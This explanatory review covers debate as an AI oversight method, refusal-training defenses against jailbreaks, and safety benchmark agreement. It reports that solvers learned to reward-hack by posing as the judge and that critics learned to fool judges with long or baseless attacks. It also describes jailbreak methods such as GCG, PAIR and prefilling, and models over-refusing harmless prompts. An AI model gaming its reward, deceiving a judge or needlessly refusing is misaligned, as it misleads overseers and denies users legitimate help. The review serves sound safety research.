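In an October 2026 experiment, debate made human judges more accurate, but most of the model judges gained little from debates on the same questions. Models trained on debate verdicts have also become slightly better at mathematics than models trained on verdicts reached without a critic. The training result depended on short critiques, because critics that could write at length learned to fool the judge.

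### People judging unfamiliar science

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. One statement in each pair is true. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the country only funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with no hidden text to quote from.

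The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but used only 172 of them to compare debate with consultancy. Each person chose a statement, followed a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
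| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

The gain from debate is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Consultants changed even more minds, but about equally often in each direction, as expected when the experimenters choose which statement the consultant defends. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

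A direct comparison between the two groups is less clear. After the session, debate judges were 8.9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, but the standard error was 7.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Debate judges also improved by 18.8 points more than consultancy judges (standard error 8.8, p = 0.03 before any correction). But they started 10 points lower, and if that was partly due to unlucky guesses, their scores would have tended to rise on a second try anyway.

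### How balancing beliefs sets the baseline

Before seeing the specific statements, each judge answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half of the judges to start with the right general belief, so they randomly removed people from the larger group where necessary. The split was close to even for debate (47 right, 45 wrong) and less even for consultancy (48 right, 32 wrong).

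Each false statement fits the false general belief, so people who hold that belief tend to choose it. Let $g$ be the share of judges whose general belief is right, and $m$ the probability that a judge's specific answer matches their general belief. The starting accuracy is then

$$g\,m+(1-g)(1-m)$$

With $g=0.5$, this is 50% for any value of $m$. The starting scores are therefore near 50% because of the design, and they are weak evidence of how much the public knows about these topics.

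The balance of right and wrong general beliefs among judges also affects the size of the gain. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with the wrong belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the right one. If 90% of judges had held the right belief and each group had improved by the same amount, the average gain would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 16. These subgroup figures are rough, and neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself after correction.

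### The same questions with model judges

Models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers tested them in two ways. In one, the model judged from its own knowledge. In the other, its instructions gave it a general belief, which was right in half of the runs and wrong in the other half.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | Own knowledge, before debate | After debate | Assigned belief, before debate | After debate |
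|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

GPT-5.2 gained significantly when it used its own knowledge (p = 0.044) but not when it was assigned a belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained significantly only with an assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.068). Among three small open models, Gemma 3 4B did worst, dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

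Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies. Working from its own knowledge, it scored 76.6% after consultancy and 78.9% after debate, which is a tie. With an assigned belief, the better protocol depended on whether that belief was right:

| Claude Sonnet 4's final accuracy (%) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right belief assigned | 93.4 | 75.0 |
| Wrong belief assigned | 8.1 | 21.0 |

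This reversal passes the test for a flip, with a p-value of about 0.004 even if the two sessions on each pair of statements count as one observation. Both rows used the same questions, so the reversal comes from the judge's starting belief, not the test domain. Consultancy would have the higher average if more than about 59% of the judges started out wrong.

The likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 tended to defer to the consultant, who argued for the truth half the time, and this pulled both groups toward 50%. A debate, by contrast, always included an argument for the view it already held. However, its instructions told it both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so it may have kept its view partly because it was following the first instruction.

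The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more than most models. A direct test would use discoveries made after the judge model's training data ends. The model would then know as little about them as the human judges, and it wouldn't need instructions to hold a false belief.

### Honest advisers and persuasive style

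The baseline in this human experiment was still assigned consultancy. *Confirmation bias* used a more honest adviser, a GPT-4 model that answered 75% of the questions correctly. The 192 participants talked with the model, knowing it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate without rebuttals. Reading them helped on questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Open debate between models showed a similar pattern in the 2024 comparison on nine tasks.

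People can also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or another style meant to exploit a bias in human judgment. These styles moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six model judges.

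Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so the gap, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order, may just mean that the first two were easier. The study included no consultancy or unaided judging, so it can't show whether debate was better than the alternatives. It does identify habits that a model could learn if its training rewarded winning.

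### How a verdict becomes a reward

Debate was first proposed in 2018 as a training method, but in most later experiments the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters against copies of themselves and made judges more accurate, which earlier training attempts had not clearly done. The debaters still had to defend assigned answers.

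In August 2026, some of the researchers behind the nine-task comparison published a version in which the model chooses its own answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition mathematics, where they could check the results. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means that another model's judgment supplies the reward. Training repeats these steps:

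1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique of that solution.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
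5. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely.

The judge never changes and has no access to the correct answer. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training, developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The main measure of success is therefore how many solutions are correct.

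The baseline leaves out the critic, so the judge sees only the solution. This setup is close to open consultancy because the model defends an answer it chose itself. A third version replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer, which gives a rough upper limit.

A simple formula shows why a critic might help. Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are right. As before, $t$ and $f$ are the probabilities that the judge accepts a right answer and a wrong one. The solver's average reward is

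$$a\,t+(1-a)\,f=f+a\,(t-f)$$

Training can increase the reward by raising the solver's accuracy $a$, which is the goal, or by raising $f$, the share of its wrong solutions that are accepted, which means writing wrong solutions that look right. In an invented example with $a=0.7$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.4$, the reward is 0.75. If the solver learns to get 80% of its wrong solutions accepted while its accuracy falls to 65%, the reward rises to about 0.87. A good critic prevents this reward hacking by keeping $f$ low.

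### Hard competition problems

Before training, the solver was slightly less accurate than the judge model, which could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with checked answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the no-critic baseline and the upper limit set by checked answers.

Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important than the 2-point lead. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is safer to use.

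The evidence comes from three training runs without a critic, four with debate and one with checked answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions. Slower training could have delayed the reward hacking. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much of the delay was due to debate.

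Debate mattered more when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than the baseline did. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further, though it had made no difference with the normal judge.

All of these debate results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and declared that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still learned to attack them because its reward depended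 only on the solver losing. The word limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

### The same idea on easier problems

In a concurrent study discussed by Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a similar game using the easier MATH dataset. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh and baseless criticism. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

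Accuracy rose even though the judge got worse. This is possible because training depends on how much more a right solution earns than a wrong one on average, which is $t-f$ in the formula above. Suppose the critic cuts $t$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and $f$ from 0.4 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but being right still raises the solver's expected reward by 0.2, down from 0.5. Training can still improve the solutions with this weaker signal.

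| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to those in AIME, a hard US school competition | The more difficult problems in MATH |
| Room to improve | About 10 points between the starting score and training with checked answers | Little, until the researchers limited the model's reasoning |
| Limit on reasoning | No fixed limit reported | 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words |
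| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Accuracy of solutions | Higher with debate than without a critic | Higher with debate when Llama judged, no clear difference when Qwen judged |
| Reliability of the judge | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell during training |

The two studies disagree about what debate does to the judge. They do not contradict each other about which method produces better solutions, though Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the data. They think the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own problems left room to improve at both solving and criticizing.

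The length of the critiques might explain the difference. Critics in the MATH experiment could write several times as much as Kenton and colleagues' critics, and those critics also exploited the judge when they had no word limit. The judge's strength probably matters too, because the critic took longer to exploit the Qwen judge than the Llama judge. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of the game, in which the critic has the last word and gains only when the judge rejects a solution. But the main version of Kenton and colleagues' game has both features, so those rules can't explain the difference.

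Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the same solver on both sets of problems, with and without a 150-word limit on critiques, and repeating each run with several seeds. If easy problems are the cause, the judge should deteriorate on MATH even when critiques are short. If long critiques are the cause, the judge should deteriorate on both sets without the word limit, and on neither set with it. Repeating the runs with a weaker judge would test the third explanation.

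### Selecting answers without training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-$n$ instead. A model writes many solutions, and the experimenters pick the one the judge scores highest out of $n$ random draws. A larger $n$ selects more strongly for solutions the judge likes, without changing the model's weights. With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the judge's favorite is picked $1-(49/50)^{10}$, or about 18%, of the time. The group selected critiques the same way, keeping those that lowered the judge's score most.

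The main experiment had only 28 questions, 10 of them in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and a smaller Qwen model judged them. In coding, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

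The reply also helped on the puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs in the Lean language. Giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate on those proofs. The same pattern appeared with several other models and with 30 randomly chosen questions, but the samples are too small to establish a reversal between domains.

Selecting stronger critiques with best-of-$n$ made no detectable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to work about as well as an optimized one. But in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Best-of-$n$ may miss the benefit of a trained critic because it treats each question separately. In a training run, the solver can learn a trick, such as posing as the judge, that fools the judge on almost every problem, and a critic that also learns has a chance to adapt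 to it.

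## Which refusal-training approach looks safest, and on which prompts?

Most approaches to refusal training score close to zero on plain harmful requests. They differ more on disguised requests, where their ranking depends on both the attack and the base model. Many of the models that resist attacks best also refuse a lot of harmless requests, so adding an over-refusal test can change which method ranks first.

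### How the approaches work

The simplest approach, fine-tuning on refusals, trains the model to imitate short refusals to harmful requests. A newer version adds answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the model also learns to stop partway through.

Adversarial training makes the model practice under attack. Write $h(x)$ for the numbers inside the network that represent a harmful request $x$, and $\delta$ for a small change to them. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is likely to comply. Training solves

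$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\ h(x)+\delta\big)$$

The inner step finds the change, up to size $\epsilon$, that makes the model most likely to comply. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway. CAT (continuous adversarial training) changes the numbers that represent the words of the prompt, and LAT (latent adversarial training) changes activations deeper in the network. An older method, R2D2, runs a real text attack during training, which takes far more compute.

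DeepRefusal removes the internal signal that the model relies on most when it refuses, then trains the model to refuse without it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeat this for up to ten rounds. Each round removes all the signals found so far, so the model has to learn a new one. They call the result fail-closed because refusal should survive the loss of any single signal.

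Circuit breakers target the internal states that precede harmful output. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy with the loss

$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\mathrm{orig}},h_{\mathrm{new}})\big)+c_r\,\|h_{\mathrm{orig}}-h_{\mathrm{new}}\|$$

The first term applies to harmful text. It falls to zero once the cosine of the angle between the new model's internal state and the original's reaches zero. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps the two models alike. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights. After training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to drift into meaningless text.

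Models can also learn to reason about a safety policy before they answer, as OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to do. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write out its reasoning about harmful requests under a set of guidelines. They kept the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then trained a smaller model on those examples without showing it the guidelines.

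The last approach, safe completion, rewards safe partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used it for GPT-5. One grader gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is $h\cdot s$. In an invented example, a full answer to a risky question scores $h=1$ and $s=0.2$, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details scores $h=0.6$ and $s=0.9$, for a reward of 0.54, so training favors it.

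### Plain harmful requests

Coalson and Hong trained or obtained 25 defended models, one for each combination of five methods and five base models. On 200 undisguised harmful requests, 24 of the 25 had an attack success rate of 0.5% or less. The exception was refusal training on Gemma2-9B, at 2.0%. The base models had already had safety training and answered only 1.0% to 2.5% of these requests, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

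Plain requests do show differences between methods when the base model rarely refuses. Zou and colleagues' Mistral model, which had no refusal training, answered 57.8% of such requests. An R2D2 version answered 16.5%, and a circuit-breaker version answered 4.9%.

Two refusal-training methods can perform similarly on plain requests but very differently on other prompts. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary refusal training with the paper's own method, ReFAT, which resembles DeepRefusal. On Llama3-8B, the refusal-trained model answered 4.9% of plain requests and the ReFAT model 7.6%, a gap that chance could explain. When a second model had rewritten the requests to get past refusals, the refusal-trained model answered 29.1% and the ReFAT model 11.5%.

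### Disguised requests

Coalson and Hong ran six attacks on each model. The table gives success rates for two of these attacks. GCG is an automated search that uses the model's internals, and PAIR has another model rewrite the request.

| GCG / PAIR (%) | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.0 / 11.0 | 17.5 / 18.5 | 59.5 / 31.0 | 40.0 / 32.0 | 46.0 / 27.0 |
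| Refusal training | 3.5 / 9.0 | 8.5 / 4.5 | 8.0 / 5.5 | 23.5 / 31.5 | 43.0 / 10.0 |
| CAT | 19.5 / 31.0 | 1.0 / 15.5 | 2.0 / 15.5 | 6.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 |
| LAT | 1.0 / 6.0 | 4.5 / 5.5 | 3.5 / 15.0 | 1.0 / 17.5 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.5 / 5.5 | 2.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 13.0 | 11.0 / 26.0 | 11.0 / 4.5 |
| Fail-closed | 1.5 / 4.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

Comparing five methods two at a time on each of five base models gives 50 pairs. The same method leads against both the GCG and PAIR attacks in 31 pairs, the lead switches in 16, and the two methods score equally on one of the attacks in 3. Both leads exceed 1.96 standard errors in only four of the 16 reversals, and only one reversal survives a Bonferroni correction for 50 pairs. In that reversal, on Llama3-8B, CAT beats refusal training by 7.5 points against GCG but loses to it by 11 points against PAIR.

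Which technique looks safer depends as much on the base model as on the attack. On Llama2-7B, refusal training beats CAT against both attacks, and CAT leaves the model more vulnerable to PAIR than it was before. The ranking reverses for both attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, so a paper that tested only one of these base models would have reported a clear winner.

A third kind of attack, which retries many random variations of a request, reverses the Llama2-7B result. It eventually succeeded on 58% of requests against the refusal-trained model and 22% against the CAT model. The gap was already wide after 1,200 tries per request, when the success rates were 40.7% against the refusal-trained model and 17.3% against CAT.

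The clearest reversals involve the fail-closed method on Gemma2-9B. Against PAIR, it had an attack success rate of 3.0%, compared with 17.5% for LAT, 23.0% for CAT and 26.0% for DeepRefusal. Against an attack that scrambles the request, it did worse than all three, with a rate of 21.5%, compared with 6.0% for CAT and 0% for LAT and DeepRefusal. These reversals would remain statistically significant after correcting for all 750 combinations of base model, method pair and attack pair. Coalson and Hong suggest that the larger Gemma model may be better at unscrambling the request, but the still larger Qwen model was much less vulnerable.

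Averaged over all six attacks and five base models, the fail-closed method had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.6%. LAT came second at 2.1%, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). DeepRefusal averaged 3.3%, CAT 4.5% and refusal training 11.1%. Other researchers designed the attacks and harmful prompts, but Coalson and Hong chose which training round of their fail-closed method to report by testing each round on 50 separate prompts with five of the same six attacks. They describe no such selection for the other methods.

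Two papers use the name "refusal training" for different methods and disagree about whether it is safer than CAT. On Llama3-8B, Yu and colleagues found that PAIR attacks succeeded 16.1% of the time against CAT and 29.1% against refusal training. On the same model, Coalson and Hong found a similar rate for CAT, 15.5%, but only 4.5% for refusal training. Yu and colleagues trained on ordinary refusals, whereas Coalson and Hong used the version that teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The papers also used different scorers, but the difference in training is the likelier explanation for such a large gap.

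### Circuit breakers against adversarial training

Zou and colleagues compared their method with R2D2 on Mistral-7B, using about 240 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Attack success rate (%) | Base model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
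| Translation, average of six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Translation into Thai | 31.2 | 1.7 | 12.8 |

Circuit breakers did better on plain requests and on seven of the nine attacks in the full comparison. R2D2 did better on GCG and translation. Its lead on GCG is small enough to be due to chance, and R2D2 had trained against that attack. Its 11-point lead in Thai is too large to be due to chance, so the ranking does reverse between PAIR, where circuit breakers did better, and Thai requests. The Thai lead may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since the R2D2 model also refused 10.6% of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, compared with 3.4% for the circuit-breaker model.

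The choice of tests did not favor R2D2 overall. Three of the circuit-breaker paper's authors had earlier helped design GCG, and the paper added three attacks of its own, all of which R2D2 handled much worse. One of these attacks lets the attacker write the start of the model's answer. It succeeded 3.3% of the time against Llama3-8B with circuit breakers. In Coalson and Hong's version, the fail-closed model built on Llama3-8B answered more than 80% of harmful requests, although it had averaged only 0.5% across the six main attacks. The prompts and openings differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it shows how much a low average can depend on which attacks it includes.

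Zou and colleagues also tested whether protection transfers between kinds of harm. They divided the training data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Protection transferred more evenly in Mistral models. A ranking from a test of cybercrime requests may therefore not hold for other harms, particularly if only some of the methods were trained on cybercrime data.

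Automated attacks may not predict how well a model resists human attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other controls. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers alone but did worse against human testers.

### Reasoning on unfamiliar prompts

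Some orderings did not depend on the test at all. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same harmful requests, once with plain refusals and once with reasoning that led to a refusal. Training contained no disguised requests. These are the attack success rates with the larger of two training sets:

| Attack success rate (%) | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
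|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Published jailbreak templates | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Coded requests | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Reworded requests | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive requests | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Reasoning led in all ten comparisons, and also in all ten with the smaller training set. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points on plain requests to 94.5 on coded ones. More refusal data did not reliably help the refusal-trained models. Moving to the larger set raised the success rate of jailbreak-template attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 45.5%.

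Wang and colleagues argue that refusal-trained models have the knowledge needed to recognize these attacks but often fail to use it. When they sampled 64 answers from the 8-billion-parameter refusal model and counted only the best one, its attack success rate on jailbreak templates fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. On this view, short refusals train a model to respond to superficial features of a request, and reasoning makes it take the request's purpose into account.

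On Llama3-8B, LAT and circuit breakers, which alter the model's internal states, did at least as well as reasoning. All three had an attack success rate of zero on plain and coded requests. On persuasive requests, the rate was 26% for the reasoning model, 2% for LAT and 4% for circuit breakers. The percentages suggest that the persuasive test had only 50 prompts, but the gap is still larger than chance would explain. The team built the reasoning model itself and used released versions of the other two, so any advantage from tuning should have favored reasoning.

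After reading successful PAIR attacks, the reasoning model's developers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's attack success rate from 68% to 14% but left the refusal-trained model's at 96%. Because the developers wrote the guideline after seeing the attacks, the 14% doesn't show how the reasoning model would handle a new kind of disguise.

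### Requests with unclear intent

Yuan and colleagues call requests dual-use when they are neither plainly harmful nor disguised. For example, a question about igniting fireworks from a distance could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. They show that o3 fully answered one such technical question but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, says that refusal training works quite well on obviously harmful prompts but has problems with dual-use ones.

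OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It ran a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions, with o3, which was trained to refuse. Those two models differ in many other ways, including their training data and general ability.

| Safe completions compared with refusal training | Malicious prompts | Dual-use prompts |
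|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers, controlled experiment | About the same | Higher |
| Share of safe answers, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 10 points higher | 9 points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled experiment (1–4 scale) | More than 1 point higher | Slightly higher |

The dual-use gain appears in both comparisons, so safe-completion training probably caused at least part of it. The 10-point gain on malicious prompts did not appear in the controlled experiment, so GPT-5's other improvements could explain it. Yuan and colleagues think instead that stronger models learn safe completion better. In the controlled experiment, safe completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, the largest category, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe.

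The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3, and safe-completion training rewards those additions. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a more independent check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, covering all three kinds of intent. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's more helpful 30% of the time.

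Counting unsafe answers also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was as safe as its comparison model on these prompts and about half a point more helpful.

OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy and built the automated graders. Its refusal-trained and safe-completion models both reason about a policy, so these results don't show how safe completions would compare with LAT or circuit breakers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle course. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only what the model says afterward, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

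### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest is a collection of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Coalson and Hong tested their models on 50 of them. In this table, the first number is the average attack success rate over the six attacks, and the second is the share of XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Attacks answered / harmless prompts refused (%) | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
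|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.2 / 28 | 10.9 / 2 | 40.9 / 2 | 47.5 / 0 | 28.5 / 6 |
| Refusal training | 2.2 / 70 | 2.2 / 74 | 2.6 / 60 | 39.6 / 0 | 9.0 / 2 |
| CAT | 8.8 / 80 | 3.0 / 82 | 3.4 / 36 | 6.6 / 28 | 1.0 / 42 |
| LAT | 1.3 / 90 | 2.0 / 40 | 3.3 / 24 | 3.2 / 26 | 0.6 / 14 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9 / 40 | 1.8 / 30 | 2.5 / 66 | 7.4 / 38 | 2.7 / 28 |
| Fail-closed | 1.0 / 54 | 0.5 / 8 | 1.1 / 12 | 4.6 / 24 | 1.1 / 4 |

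Of the 50 pairs of methods, 21 change order when ranked by how few harmless prompts they refuse instead of how well they resist attacks. None of these reversals occur on Llama3-8B, because the methods that resist attacks best there also refuse the fewest harmless prompts. Six of the 21 are clearly larger than chance would explain on both measures, and a seventh is borderline. All seven involve refusal training on the two largest models, where it was the weakest defense but refused almost no harmless prompts. On Gemma2-9B, refusal training had barely changed the model.

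In seven other pairs, the methods differ significantly only on XSTest. On Llama2-7B, for example, LAT has the lowest attack success rate of the four methods that Coalson and Hong took from earlier work, but its 0.6-point lead over DeepRefusal could be due to chance. LAT refuses 90% of the harmless prompts, while DeepRefusal refuses 40%. If half of all requests were attacks and half were harmless prompts that resemble them, LAT would handle 45.6% of requests wrongly and DeepRefusal 20.9%.

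By the break-even formula, LAT would make fewer mistakes only if attacks made up more than about 99% of requests. Even if answering an attack counts as ten times as bad as refusing a harmless question, the break-even share is 89%.

The weighting matters much more when comparing LAT with refusal training on Gemma2-9B. LAT answers attacks at a rate 36.4 percentage points lower, but refuses harmless prompts at a rate 26 points higher. It makes fewer mistakes if attacks make up more than 42% of requests. If answering an attack counts as ten times as bad as refusing a harmless prompt, LAT is better when attacks exceed about 7%.

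These figures overstate how often the models would refuse in ordinary use, because XSTest consists of borderline cases. LAT on Llama2-7B refused 13% of 1,000 everyday requests, and DeepRefusal refused 4%. The XSTest sample is also small, and fail-closed training used 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably improved its results. Differences in scoring add further uncertainty. Yu and colleagues reported that LAT on Llama3-8B complied with 98% of XSTest prompts, while Coalson and Hong, who scored responses by keyword, reported 60%.

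Zou and colleagues used XSTest prompts in training too, but measured over-refusal on real conversations. In one experiment, they compared circuit breakers with a detector they built, which reads the model's internal states and stops any answer that looks harmful. They set the detector's sensitivity so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the circuit-breaker model, and on Llama-3 both refused 6.2%. Across plain requests and four attacks, the average attack success rate was 6.8% with the detector and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The circuit breakers' lead can't come from refusing more harmless requests. However, the attacks had not been designed to evade the detector.

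## Do safety benchmarks agree on which model is safer?

Safety benchmarks often rank the same two models differently, although their rankings match much more closely when they test the same behavior. Five studies from 2026 measured this by running the same models on several benchmarks. They compared finished models, which differ in size, training data and training method all at once, so the results show how much the choice of benchmark can change a ranking of models but give only indirect evidence of whether it would reorder two training methods. Two methods applied to the same base model may produce closer scores than two unrelated models do, which would make their order easier to reverse.

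### Separating the prompts from the scorer

When two benchmarks disagree, the cause could be their prompts or their scorers. To separate the two, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, November 2026) collected models' answers to the prompts from five benchmarks and scored them with all five benchmarks' scorers, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to give similar results.

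All 13 models were open. Four were ordinary chat models, three had been altered to stop them refusing, and six were versions that users had fine-tuned, some for specialist fields such as finance or medicine.

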